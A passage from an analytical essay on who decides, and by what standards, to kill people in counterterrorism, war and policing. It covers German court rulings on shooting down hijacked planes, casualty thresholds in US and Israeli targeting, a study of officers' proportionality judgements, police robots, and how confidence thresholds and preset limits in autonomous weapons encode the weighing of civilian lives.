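The court found no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane with only attackers on board, because doing so treats them as responsible for what they have chosen to do. They can also save themselves at any time by turning away. In the court's words, this "lowers the weight" of the interference with their right to life. The reasoning is close to philosophers' idea of liability. Courts rarely say openly, as this one did, that a harm has less weight because of the victim's conduct.

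The judges still gave weight to the attackers' lives, checking that shooting could save lives, that no milder means would work equally well and that the harm was proportionate. They also required whoever gives the order to weigh, in each case, the danger of debris killing people on the ground, whereas the presence of innocent passengers ruled out shooting altogether.

Even so, the court struck down this part of section 14(3) in 2006, because it read the Basic Law as letting the armed forces help in disasters but not use military weapons there. In 2012 the full court allowed such weapons in exceptional catastrophes, but it did not lift the ban on shooting down planes with innocent passengers on board.

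The 2006 judgment also left open whether someone who shot down such a plane anyway would be guilty of a crime. Parliament may not authorise the killing in advance, but a criminal court might still decide not to punish the minister who ordered it or the pilot who fired.

### One minister or the whole cabinet

When a disaster affects more than one of Germany's federal states, the Basic Law gives the power to deploy the armed forces to the Federal Government, meaning the chancellor and ministers acting together. The Aviation Security Act let the defence minister decide, in consultation with the interior minister, if the cabinet could not do so in time. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court objected that this exception would become the normal case when planes were hijacked, and held that urgency could not justify it. In 2013 the court ruled on the provision directly and struck it down, so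 only the cabinet as a whole may order such a deployment, even in an urgent case.

The rule has an obvious drawback, since a plane may reach its target before the ministers can confer. The court had already observed in 2006 that there would generally be too little time for a cabinet decision. Of the theories of standing, the appeal to better judgement gives the rule little support, because a well-briefed defence minister might decide better than a hurried cabinet. The rule makes more sense if the power belongs to a public office and nobody else may exercise it, however competent they are. The court also reasoned that a decision by the whole cabinet takes more account of the federal states, in whose area of responsibility the armed forces would be acting.

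### From a state's own people to foreigners in war

Burri and the German court both object to sacrificing a few people to save many. Burri counts unequal treatment as a reason against redirecting the bombs, but thinks saving enough lives can outweigh it. The court held that dignity rules out killing the passengers, however many lives that would save. Its reasoning would not necessarily rule out the British plan, because the British would not have fired the bombs themselves and each person in the bombs' path would have faced a risk rather than near-certain death.

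The two cases also differed in whether the people at risk could challenge the decision. Germany's parliament passed its law openly, and people who might one day be on a hijacked plane could challenge it before anyone was shot down. Londoners could not challenge the British plan, because it would have failed if the Germans had heard of it.

Both decisions concerned people whom the state had a duty to protect. In Germany this included foreigners on board, since the right to life in the Basic Law does not depend on citizenship. But the court described the shootings it forbade as deployments "outside of a state of war". It also left open whether people might have a duty to sacrifice their lives when an attack threatens to destroy the state.

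In June 1944 the British authorities were also considering terror-bombing German towns in reprisal for the flying bombs. The equality argument against endangering South London did not cover the people of those towns, because the British government did not owe them an equal share of its protection. Any objection on their behalf would have to rest on their right not to be attacked. In war, the rule of proportionality lets a commander accept some civilian deaths when bombing a military target, but the German parliament may not let a minister accept such deaths over Frankfurt in peacetime, even to save more people.

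## How armed forces and police assign the decision

In a large air campaign, commanders may have to decide many times a day whether a target is worth the civilian deaths an attack would cause. Armed forces cope by splitting the decision between several people, and sometimes by fixing in advance how many civilian deaths each rank may accept. Police forces traditionally leave the decision to the officer holding the gun.

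### From a nominated target to a strike

Suppose an air force wants to destroy an ammunition store in a town. Intelligence analysts nominate the building as a target and give their evidence that the enemy uses it. Planners check that it is not on a list of protected sites, such as hospitals, and estimate how many civilians an attack would kill. If the number is high, they look for a smaller bomb, a different fuse or an hour when the street is empty. A military lawyer advises on whether the plan is lawful. An officer who can approve strikes, whom US forces call the target engagement authority, decides whether to go ahead. A pilot or drone crew then carries out the attack.

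The officer who approves a strike usually has only an estimate of the people near the target. US planners work from a classified manual and use software to help predict the harm a strike will do, according to Defense Daily, a trade publication. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told the publication that his team had relied on old census figures. He also said that the Pentagon does not compare the deaths it predicts with the deaths that occur, so it cannot know how accurate its estimates are. A Pentagon spokesman replied that too many things affect civilian casualties for statistics on a single tool to be practical.

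Much depends on the estimate, as an American strike in Mosul showed in March 2017. A brigadier general approved dropping a 500-pound bomb on two snipers on the second floor of a building. According to the Pentagon's investigation, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the general did not know how many people were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused the strike if he had known.

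### Casualty thresholds

A casualty threshold is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher rank. US doctrine called it the non-combatant casualty value. Peter Gersten, a retired air force colonel, traces it to the first day of the American war in Afghanistan, 7 October 2001. A drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walking to his car with four people around him. Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell, was sure the four were bodyguards. A lawyer at headquarters in Florida said nobody could prove it and told the general running the air war not to fire, and Omar drove away.

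Some months later, US Central Command, which ran the war, held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. According to Gersten, the main purpose was to stop lawyers and other "second guessers" from overriding commanders. If the limit was six and four people stood near the target, the general could fire. So the threshold began largely as a way to free commanders to act, though human rights groups later defended it as a restraint.

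The limit was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In the later campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, it was zero for most targets until the end of 2016, when the rules became looser. The limit also varied with the target. Gersten gives a limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander, but he gives no general figure for Afghanistan.

An officer who wanted to exceed the limit had to ask the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defence secretary or even the president. Gersten sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a value of 15. He says Austin always told him to do what he thought best. If so, the rule made Gersten stop and ask without adding a second person's judgement to his own.

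A threshold determines who must approve a strike, not whether the strike is proportionate. Suppose an officer needs higher approval for any strike expected to kill more than 20 civilians. The officer would not need it for an attack on a single lookout that is expected to kill 19 civilians, though the harm is surely excessive, but would need it for an attack expected to kill 21 that stops a rocket from hitting a crowded station. The law still requires the officer to refuse the first attack, but with a threshold in place, the officer may stop weighing civilian harm against military advantage once the estimate falls below it.

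Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without thresholds, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths they would accept. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower thresholds led to fewer civilian deaths. David Deptula, a retired general who helped run the air war in 2001, objected that a threshold of zero goes well beyond what the law requires and prolongs wars, which gives a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Garlasco thought the thresholds served little purpose as long as nobody could trust the estimates.

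The Pentagon dropped the threshold values from its doctrine in 2018, saying it had found them neither effective nor useful. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) still cites a 2023 instruction on civilian harm but does not mention thresholds. Orders for particular operations may still set limits. According to War on the Rocks, US procedure allows a strike only if the expected civilian harm is below an authorised level.

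Current and former officials say that the Trump administration lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). In 2025 the administration also ended a programme under which planners were to map where civilians were before an attack. Senior officers had advised against ending it, and by August 2026 its partial restoration was possible (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). According to Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, the Pentagon cut key civilian-protection staff and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

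The Department of War says that its forces routinely follow standards more protective than the law requires. It counts 153 civilians killed by US operations in 2025, all in three air strikes in Yemen.

### Limits and reviews in Gaza

Much more is known about the thresholds Israel used in Gaza. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, draws on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Israeli protocols set four limits on the number of civilians a strike could put at risk: none, up to five, up to ten or up to 20. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit rarely reached ten.

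At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli high command gave mid-ranking officers standing authority to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even to kill the lowest-ranking fighters at home with their families. A senior officer said the military leadership did this because it believed Israel's existence was under threat.

The next evening, the high command ruled that all strikes together could endanger no more than 500 civilians a day. The army called this cap a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, said mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota. The high command removed the cap two days later. Without a daily cap, a limit on each strike does not limit the total, since 50 strikes that each stay within a limit of 20 can kill 1,000 people.

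Senior generals, and sometimes political leaders, occasionally approved strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when striking low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat. By late January, they needed it for nearly all strikes that endangered more than ten civilians, except those on the most senior commanders. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered ten or fewer.

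+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. One said officers were allowed to kill up to 20 civilians for each junior target, and another put the limit at 15. An officer identified as B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. The sources said officers applied the limit to all suspected junior fighters, without weighing the military advantage against the civilian harm in each case.

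Many of the targets came from Lavender, a program that used AI to rate nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The sources said that the army approved sweeping use of it after checking several hundred names and finding it right about 90 per cent of the time. B. told the magazine that he then spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man, and that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

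Junior people also made some of the larger decisions. B. said that when there were too few targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings. Another source added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. He said that in retrospect this seemed a serious decision, and that people at his level made it without asking anyone senior.

The casualty limit affects the total number of deaths much more than the program's error rate does. Suppose officers order 100 strikes, and each kills the marked man and ten civilians in the house with him. If one marked man in ten is also a civilian, the strikes kill 90 fighters and 1,010 civilians, or about 11 civilians for each fighter. If the program made no mistakes, the ratio would still be ten to one. If it made the same mistakes but each strike killed only five other people, the ratio would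 be less than six to one. The errors also matter because ten of the 100 strikes kill a family without hitting a fighter.

The Israeli army rejects much of this account. Its reply, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. According to the reply, analysts must independently verify every target, and army procedures require an individual assessment of the expected advantage and civilian harm. The army later acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently followed the law.

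The sources for the Lavender story are anonymous, but Kingsley's findings support some of their claims. The Times verified the military orders, including the limit of 20, with officers who knew their content. At least eight officers said the checks varied between units. Some units confirmed a man as a fighter only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing, whereas three officers described units where a listing in Lavender was enough. The army denies that this was its policy. B.'s account of 20-second checks may well be true of some units, but probably not of the whole army.

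Even a strict limit protects people only if officers know how many are in the building. Officers often relied on a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone activity to estimate what share of residents remained in each. They then assumed that the same share remained in every building in the sector. If a quarter of a sector's residents seemed to remain, officers would count four people in a house that had 16 residents before the war.

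Before the war, 16 people lived in the Malaka family's house in Gaza City. On 16 November 2023, most of the neighbourhood had left, but relatives had moved into the house and 52 people were sheltering there. The model would have estimated only a handful. An Israeli strike killed at least 42 of the 52, according to two survivors. The army said the strike was aimed at a tunnel.

### The reasonable military commander

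None of these numbers comes from the law. To decide whether an attack was proportionate, lawyers ask what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. When the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić in 2003, its version of this test was whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

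A commander who could easily have found out that a building was full of families, but did not try, fails this test even if he sincerely believed it was empty. A commander who took proper care can pass even if many people died. Broude and Levy (2019) note that investigators may consider only the information available when the decision was made. They designed an experiment to test whether knowing the outcome still affects experts' judgement.

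In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably put different values on military advantage and civilian harm. It suggested that the commander's values should count. It admitted that commanders with different training and experience would not always agree in close cases, but expected that in many cases they would agree that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

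The committee would have a profession set the weights. That makes most sense if members of the profession judge the matter better than other people do and agree enough for their judgement to serve as a standard.

### Do commanders agree?

*Unreliable Protection*, an experiment by Daniel Statman and colleagues, found little agreement among experts. The researchers questioned 234 officers, slightly more than half of them American and the rest Israeli, and 960 members of the American public. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) describes the experiment's design and results more fully.

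All participants read about a state that was defending itself against an unjust invasion and could attack two targets near a densely populated area. One was the enemy's general headquarters, whose loss would seriously weaken the enemy's ability to run the war. The other was a fairly small air base, one of three. Participants were told that no less harmful attack would achieve the same advantage, so they had only to judge proportionality. They could allow no civilian deaths, allow almost any number, name a maximum, or say they could not give a reasoned answer.

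The table shows the maximum number of civilian deaths allowed by those who named one. The ranges cover the middle half of the answers.

| Group | Headquarters: median (middle half) | Air base: median (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) |
| American public | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) |

Even among the middle half of academics, some would accept ten times as many deaths as others to destroy the headquarters. The officers' answers also varied widely, and a few very large ones raised their average for the headquarters to more than 11,000 deaths.

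Combat experience made no real difference to the officers' answers, but nationality did. American officers allowed more deaths than Israeli officers and agreed less with one another. For the headquarters, the gap between the Americans' lower and upper quartiles was 5.4 times their median. Statman and colleagues had proposed that the gap be no larger than the median, and no group of experts met that standard. Irrelevant details, such as the order in which the targets appeared, had no detectable effect on the officers, whereas the academics and the public were swayed by at least one such detail.

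The experiment has limits. The figures for the headquarters come from only 66 academics and 99 officers, because many participants did not name a number. A real commander would also have a staff, a lawyer and much more information than a short written scenario provides. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar who commented on the study, suggests that some participants disagreed about how much military advantage the attack would bring, rather than about the value of lives. Answers to an imaginary case also cannot show what officers would accept after an attack on their own country. No one would have predicted the order of 7 October from the Israeli officers' relative restraint in the study.

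Amichai Cohen, another legal scholar who commented on the study, thinks it looks for the wrong thing, because the rule of proportionality was meant to make commanders take care rather than to produce a number. In his view, they must gather the information a reasonable commander would gather, plan the attack to reduce harm, warn civilians where possible and investigate afterwards. He notes that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone of breaking the rule, the attackers had also failed to take precautions. Cohen's version is easier to apply, but a commander who has taken every precaution must still decide whether the attack would kill too many civilians.

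Suppose an attack on the headquarters will kill 100 civilians. Of the officers who named a number, at least half would forbid the attack and at least a quarter would allow it. A prosecutor could hardly prove that no reasonable commander would have ordered it. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan accept that courts can therefore convict only in rare cases. They add that experts agree about extreme cases, and that the requirement of necessity still protects civilians when it is unclear whether an attack is proportionate.

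Commanders do have some relevant expertise. Unlike most civilians, they know what a bomb does to a building, how far an army depends on its headquarters and which intelligence reports to distrust. But the study gives no reason to think that they can work out from this knowledge how many lives the headquarters is worth. On Raz's view, an officer has authority over others only if they would act better by following her judgement than their own. That is hard to establish when equally experienced colleagues would accept several times as many deaths, or only a fraction of them.

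Public office may be a better basis for leaving the weighing to commanders, since a state can appoint them, give them limits and hold them to account. A threshold helps in one way, by replacing officers' private limits with a single one that a superior has chosen and can be asked to defend. But people can ask only if they know about the threshold, and the public learned of the Israeli order of 7 October from journalists. Accountability afterwards was weak too. By December 2024, Israel was known to have dismissed only two officers over the air campaign, for a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers, and had charged nobody.

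### Police and the moment of firing

Police may use lethal force only as a last resort. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) sets out the international standards. A 1979 UN code lets police use force only when it is "strictly necessary", and principles that a UN congress adopted in 1990 restrict firearms to grave dangers, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Unlike soldiers, who may bomb enemy soldiers asleep in their barracks, police may not shoot any class of people on sight, including murderers. They also have no military advantage to weigh against bystanders' lives.

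Strict necessity therefore protects the person targeted as well as bystanders, much as the philosophers' version does. It usually has to be judged on the spot, because a man may drop his knife and stop being a threat before a second shot is fired. A senior officer who approved the shooting an hour earlier could not have known that he would drop it.

But the officer who fires may rely on what others have told them. In 1988, British soldiers helping the police in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish republican armed group. Their superiors had told them that the three had brought in a car bomb and could set it off by remote control. The suspects carried no weapons or detonator, and there was no bomb in their car.

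The case reached the European Court of Human Rights as *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995). The European Convention on Human Rights allows the state to kill only when the force used is "absolutely necessary". The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot. It still held, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them, and had made too little allowance for the chance that their intelligence was wrong. The soldiers had also resorted to lethal force almost automatically. On this view, whoever plans an operation shares responsibility for whether the killing is necessary, even if someone else fires.

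Remote-controlled robots move even more of the decision away from the scene. In July 2016, a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and took cover in a college building. After hours of failed negotiation, the police chief, David Brown, approved a plan to send in a bomb-disposal robot carrying about a pound of explosive. Officers detonated the explosive near the gunman and killed him. It was apparently the first time American police had used a robot to kill someone.

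People chose the target and when to strike, so the robot was not an autonomous weapon. But using it changed what they had to judge. An officer facing a gunman may have to shoot at once to save her own life, while the operator of a robot is in no such danger. Brown argued that the alternatives would have put his officers in grave danger. That is a good reason only if the police could not safely have waited or used something less deadly. The police also planned the killing, and a superior approved it, which makes it more like an air strike than an ordinary police shooting.

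In 2022, San Francisco's police asked for a written policy that would let them kill with robots. California law requires elected local bodies to approve the police's use of military equipment, so the request went to the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. On 29 November the board voted 8–3 to let the police use robots to kill when the risk of death to the public or officers was imminent and outweighed any other option. Only a few of the most senior officers could give the order, and only after trying other tactics or concluding that those tactics would fail. The policy combined the police standard of necessity with the military practice of reserving some decisions to kill for higher ranks. A week later, after protests, the board reversed its decision, banned lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

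With fully autonomous weapons, no officer would judge whether force is necessary at the moment of firing. Human Rights Watch argues that these weapons could misinterpret a suspect's tone of voice or expression and could not talk him into surrendering. He might also behave differently in front of a machine, which could wrongly classify his fear as aggression. Such a weapon could take the risk of waiting, but waiting helps only if the weapon can detect when the threat has ended.

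## How the weighing of lives gets into software

An autonomous weapon fires according to decisions that people made earlier, often without thinking of them as decisions about killing. Suppose an army wants a drone that will search part of the front line for enemy tanks and destroy them without a radio link to an operator. Before the drone takes off, people have to make at least six choices that affect who dies.

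| Choice | Who usually makes it | How a bad choice kills the wrong people |
|---|---|---|
| Target categories: what the drone may attack | The procurement office, in its specification | "Military vehicles" takes in lorries that look like civilian ones |
| Training labels: what the example images are said to show | The company's engineers, or people they hire to sort images | Software that learned from mislabelled tractors attacks tractors |
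| Confidence threshold: how sure the software must be of a match | Engineers, with an eye to the buyer's tests | A low threshold lets through more mistakes |
| Permitted area and duration | The commander | A road that is empty at night fills with cars in the morning |
| Military value: what destroying a target is assumed to be worth | The commander's staff, unless they keep a figure the company supplied | A derelict tank counts for as much as a working one |
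| Rule for breaking off | Engineers decide what the drone can detect, and the commander decides what should stop it; an operator can intervene only over a working link | The drone carries on when a family walks up |

A weapon that targets the category "person" is far more dangerous to civilians than one that targets "tank", because few civilians own a tank. Small teams can now build weapons that target people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Russian freelancers who used the company's AI model, Claude, to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The software could select targets, including people, and detonate without a human's approval. The group trained it on Ukrainian combat footage, sorted the targets into "enemy" and "friendly", neither of which fits a civilian, and listed Russian systems as off limits. Anthropic banned the accounts and judged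 that the group was a small freelance team, not a state body, so the engineers apparently chose both the categories and the labels.

Software can also learn to rely on misleading features when its training images are labelled correctly. In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues (2025) imagine a program that helps a submarine's crew identify ships. It cannot determine whether a fishing boat is military or civilian because it treats the boat's harpoon as a sign of a military vessel. In their design, the program highlights the part of the image that influenced its classification so that a crew member can see the mistake, but nobody would be checking the image on an autonomous weapon.

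Procurement offices can influence software through trials as well as specifications. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes trials of seven companies' guidance modules against moving ground targets, held to help the ministry decide what to buy. The ministry says a human still makes the decision to strike. But if a buyer of autonomous weapons scored such trials only by hits, companies would have a reason to set their thresholds low.

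The choices can also change after the army has bought the weapon. As Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out, armies designed their procurement rules for hardware, but a software update a week after the weapon arrives can greatly expand what it does.

### The moral weight in a confidence threshold

The confidence threshold looks like the most technical of these choices, but it implies a judgement about lives. Suppose a drone has found someone who may be a combatant. Let a correct strike be worth B, let killing a civilian by mistake cost C, and let p be the probability that the person is a combatant. Firing gains B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p. If holding fire gains and costs nothing, firing is better on average when

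pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(B + C).

If C is ten times B, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. If C is three times B, it is 0.75. Conversely, a threshold t implies that C is t/(1 − t) times B. A threshold of 0.5 implies that a mistaken killing is as bad as a correct strike is good, and a threshold of 0.99 implies that it is 99 times as bad.

An engineer can set the threshold without ever having thought about B or C. She might lower it from 0.91 to 0.75 because the drones keep returning from trials with their warheads unused. This reduces the implied weight of a civilian's death from ten times the value of a correct strike to three times. The drones will now attack people who have a one in four chance of being civilians.

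All this assumes that the software's score is a real probability, which depends partly on where the commander sends the drone. Suppose the software flags 90 per cent of combatants and mistakenly flags 9 per cent of civilians. When engineers test it on 500 of each, it flags 450 combatants and 45 civilians, so the probability that a flagged person is a combatant is 450/495, or about 0.91. A commander then sends it to a town where only 100 people in 1,000 are combatants. There it flags 90 combatants and 81 civilians, and the probability drops to 90/171, or about 0.53. The software hasn't changed, but attacking everyone it flags would now make sense only if killing a civilian by mistake were barely worse than a correct strike is good.

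The law gives no figure for p. Under Additional Protocol I, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that this rule cannot forbid every attack made with some doubt, because states have never fought that way. They also reject a single threshold, since they think the certainty an attacker needs depends on the situation. The formula partly supports them. If C is ten times B for an ordinary soldier, and someone about to launch a rocket at a city is five times as important a target, the threshold for attacking a man suspected of this falls from 0.91 to 0.67. This is uncomfortable, because the importance of stopping a rocket launch is no evidence that this man is about to launch one. Schmitt and Schauss offer formulas of their own but warn against using them to reduce targeting to mechanical calculation.

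That warning is justified, because the model above counts only the person the drone aims at. If C is still ten times B, a 5 per cent chance of also killing one bystander, whose death counts as much as a mistaken killing, adds an average harm of half of B and raises the threshold to about 0.95. At 10 per cent, the added harm equals B, and the drone should hold fire at any level of certainty about its target.

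The model also leaves out alternatives to firing at once. At a probability of 0.95, firing is worth 0.95B − 0.05C = 0.45B. Suppose that by waiting a minute the drone could identify the person for certain, with a one in five chance of losing him. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 0.95B = 0.76B, so the drone should wait, even though 0.95 is above the threshold.

The formula also doesn't account for correlated errors. Suppose ten drones each attack one person, with a one in ten chance that the person is a civilian. On average, one civilian dies. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten victims are civilians is one in ten billion. But if the drones share software that mistakes a shepherd's crook for a rifle, and they are flying over pasture, the chance could be as high as one in ten. The threshold is the same in both cases. Ten soldiers could make the same mistake, but one of them might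 notice and warn the others.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Some designers have tried to write the weights down where people can inspect them. In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech, funded by the US Army, built a prototype program that sits between a robot's controller and its weapons and blocks any lethal action that breaks a rule. They called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits, and tested it on a simulated drone.

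In one test, the drone found an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi, and its controller proposed an attack. The governor turned the sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as that the target was inside the permitted zone, then checked them against a list of prohibitions. Some prohibitions came from the law of war and could be changed only with two-key permission, while others came from the mission's orders. A single breach would have stopped the attack. In another test, the governor stopped an attack on enemy soldiers who had gathered in a cemetery, because the rules protected cultural sites.

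Attacking the convoy broke no prohibition. The governor also requires a rule that obliges the robot to attack, and its orders to engage enemy convoys met that condition. To check proportionality, the governor took the drone's most effective weapon, a 500-pound bomb, and searched for the release point that would do the least damage. It compared that damage with a table that rated the military necessity of targets from 1 to 5. The table allowed no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. The researchers had put the convoy at level 2. The governor found a release point that spared the hospital and the flats but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permitted the attack.

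A single cell of the table, which allows low damage at level 2, determined what could happen to the people in the taxi. Arkin's team said it had invented the table's values for the demonstration. A governor of this kind can apply weights consistently, but someone has to supply them. To find the release point that does the least damage, it also has to weigh wrecked buildings, dead civilians, dead enemy soldiers and dead friendly troops against one another, so someone has to decide how much each is worth.

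The order of the search also matters, because the governor considers a weaker weapon only if the strongest would do too much damage. In the team's made-up figures, the bomb was 90 per cent effective against a small convoy and a Hellfire missile 20 per cent, but the missile's blast was far smaller. Lazar's test of necessity would require comparing the two to see whether the bomb's extra effectiveness justified the extra danger to the taxi. The governor doesn't make that comparison once the bomb has passed its damage check.

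The design also assumes that the robot can tell combatants from civilians and measure its own uncertainty accurately, which critics of autonomous weapons doubt. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he got little feedback from the Pentagon and did not know whether it planned to use the design.

### Price tags for targets

Arkin's table works only if somebody has already rated the target. The philosopher Maciek Zając (2023) examines how much people can judge before launch. He divides a proportionality judgement into three tasks: estimating the civilian harm, estimating the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. He thinks software can estimate the harm, because physics determines what a blast does to a nearby building. People must do the other two tasks, but they can sometimes do them hours or days ahead.

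His most cautious option is to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or to forbid them from making any attack that risks more than negligible harm to civilians. He thinks this would still allow almost all air combat, most fighting at sea, and some fighting in deserts and fortified zones.

A commander could also choose one specific target, such as a railway line, and set the maximum civilian harm that destroying it would justify. The weapon estimates the harm when it arrives and holds fire if the estimate exceeds that limit. Zając stresses that some of these judgements become outdated faster than others. A railway line will probably matter as much tomorrow, but a building that the enemy's defences depend on may stop mattering within an hour.

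Zając's most disputed option puts a "price tag" on a whole class of targets. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths they would accept for destroying any tank in a given sector, and the weapon would apply that number to each tank it found. The tag would reflect only the value that destroying a tank nearly always has. If a tank was blocking a vital road, the weapon would not count the extra advantage of destroying it, so it would usually allow fewer civilian deaths than a soldier who understood the situation. Zając admits that the tag would allow too many deaths for a tank that was abandoned or belonged to a force about to surrender.

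Several lawyers object that weights fixed in advance miss the context. Marcus Wagner writes that nobody can determine beforehand how much destroying a radar installation is worth at a particular moment. Louise Doswald-Beck denies that anyone can say a factory is worth a given number of civilians. Amoroso adds that a bare count leaves out who the civilians are, and he thinks children's lives should weigh more.

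Zając replies that commanders already judge in advance whenever they fire artillery or torpedoes, which take time to arrive, and when they send a pilot to a target with a fixed limit on civilian harm. He thinks software would respect the limit better than a pilot who wants the strike to go ahead and may underestimate the harm to allow it. He grants that nobody can find an exact figure, but thinks reasonable people can agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy a tank is excessive and that killing one usually is not. He refuses to rank civilians at all, children included, because he fears that armies would come to see those ranked lower as fair targets.

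Many numbers lie between one and a hundred, however, and the weapon must be given just one. The officers in Statman and colleagues' experiment disagreed so widely that neighbouring sectors could end up with very different tags. One solution is a stricter standard that Zając takes from Adil Haque, under which an attack is wrong unless it is clearly proportionate. A commander who followed it would have to choose a number so low that hardly any informed person would call it excessive, and in many places that number might be zero.

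The comparison with human commanders shows that fixed limits are not new, but it does not show that they are a good way to decide. In Gaza, according to +972 Magazine's sources, a fixed limit replaced the weighing of each strike on a junior target. A pilot with a fixed limit can still react to something nobody foresaw, as Quéguiner's tank driver must when he sees civilians under the bridge. Zając thinks it makes no moral difference to replace a pilot who must follow preset conditions with a machine that follows them. That is true if the pilot has no discretion, but the law requires attackers to call off a strike that turns out to be excessive, which takes some discretion.

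Setting a fixed limit on civilian deaths for each type of target has another weakness, which better numbers would not fix. Suppose the limit for a tank is two, and the drone finds one parked beside a house with two people inside. The tank's engine is running, and in ten minutes it will be on an open road. The limit permits an immediate strike. An officer watching the scene would probably wait, because waiting would spare the two people and carry only a small risk of losing the tank. Software could also follow a rule for waiting, but somebody would have to think of the rule and decide how much risk of losing the tank to accept in order to save two lives.

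### The drone attacks reported in Ukraine

In 2026 journalists reported two attacks in Ukraine by drones that had chosen their own targets. The earlier attack took place in 2024, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the story first appeared in New Scientist on 10 June 2026. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

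Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) summarises Kokhanovskyy's account, in which ten quadcopters flew to the front with no video link. Piloted drones went to look afterwards, and the losses were judged to include "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Kokhanovskyy has drones to sell, and Small Wars Journal notes that the government in Kyiv has not confirmed the test. The articles that retell the story add no evidence for it.

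If he is right, most of the choices in the table at the start of this section hardly mattered. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". Drones with those instructions have to detect people and vehicles, but they don't have to tell soldiers from civilians. Whoever chose the area made that judgement for everyone in it, so p in the formula was the share of people there who were combatants. If killing a civilian by mistake is ten times as bad as a correct strike is good, more than ten in every eleven people in the area had to be combatants.

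On a heavily contested front line, that may well have been true. But a medic or a returning villager can enter an area after the drones have left, so whoever chose the area also had to judge how long it would stay free of civilians. No boundary on a map can separate soldiers who are still fighting from those who are wounded or trying to surrender.

Officially, Ukraine does not let AI control the final stage of an attack. Tom's Hardware reported that officials at the same press event said the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax this rule. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has since said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets on their own.

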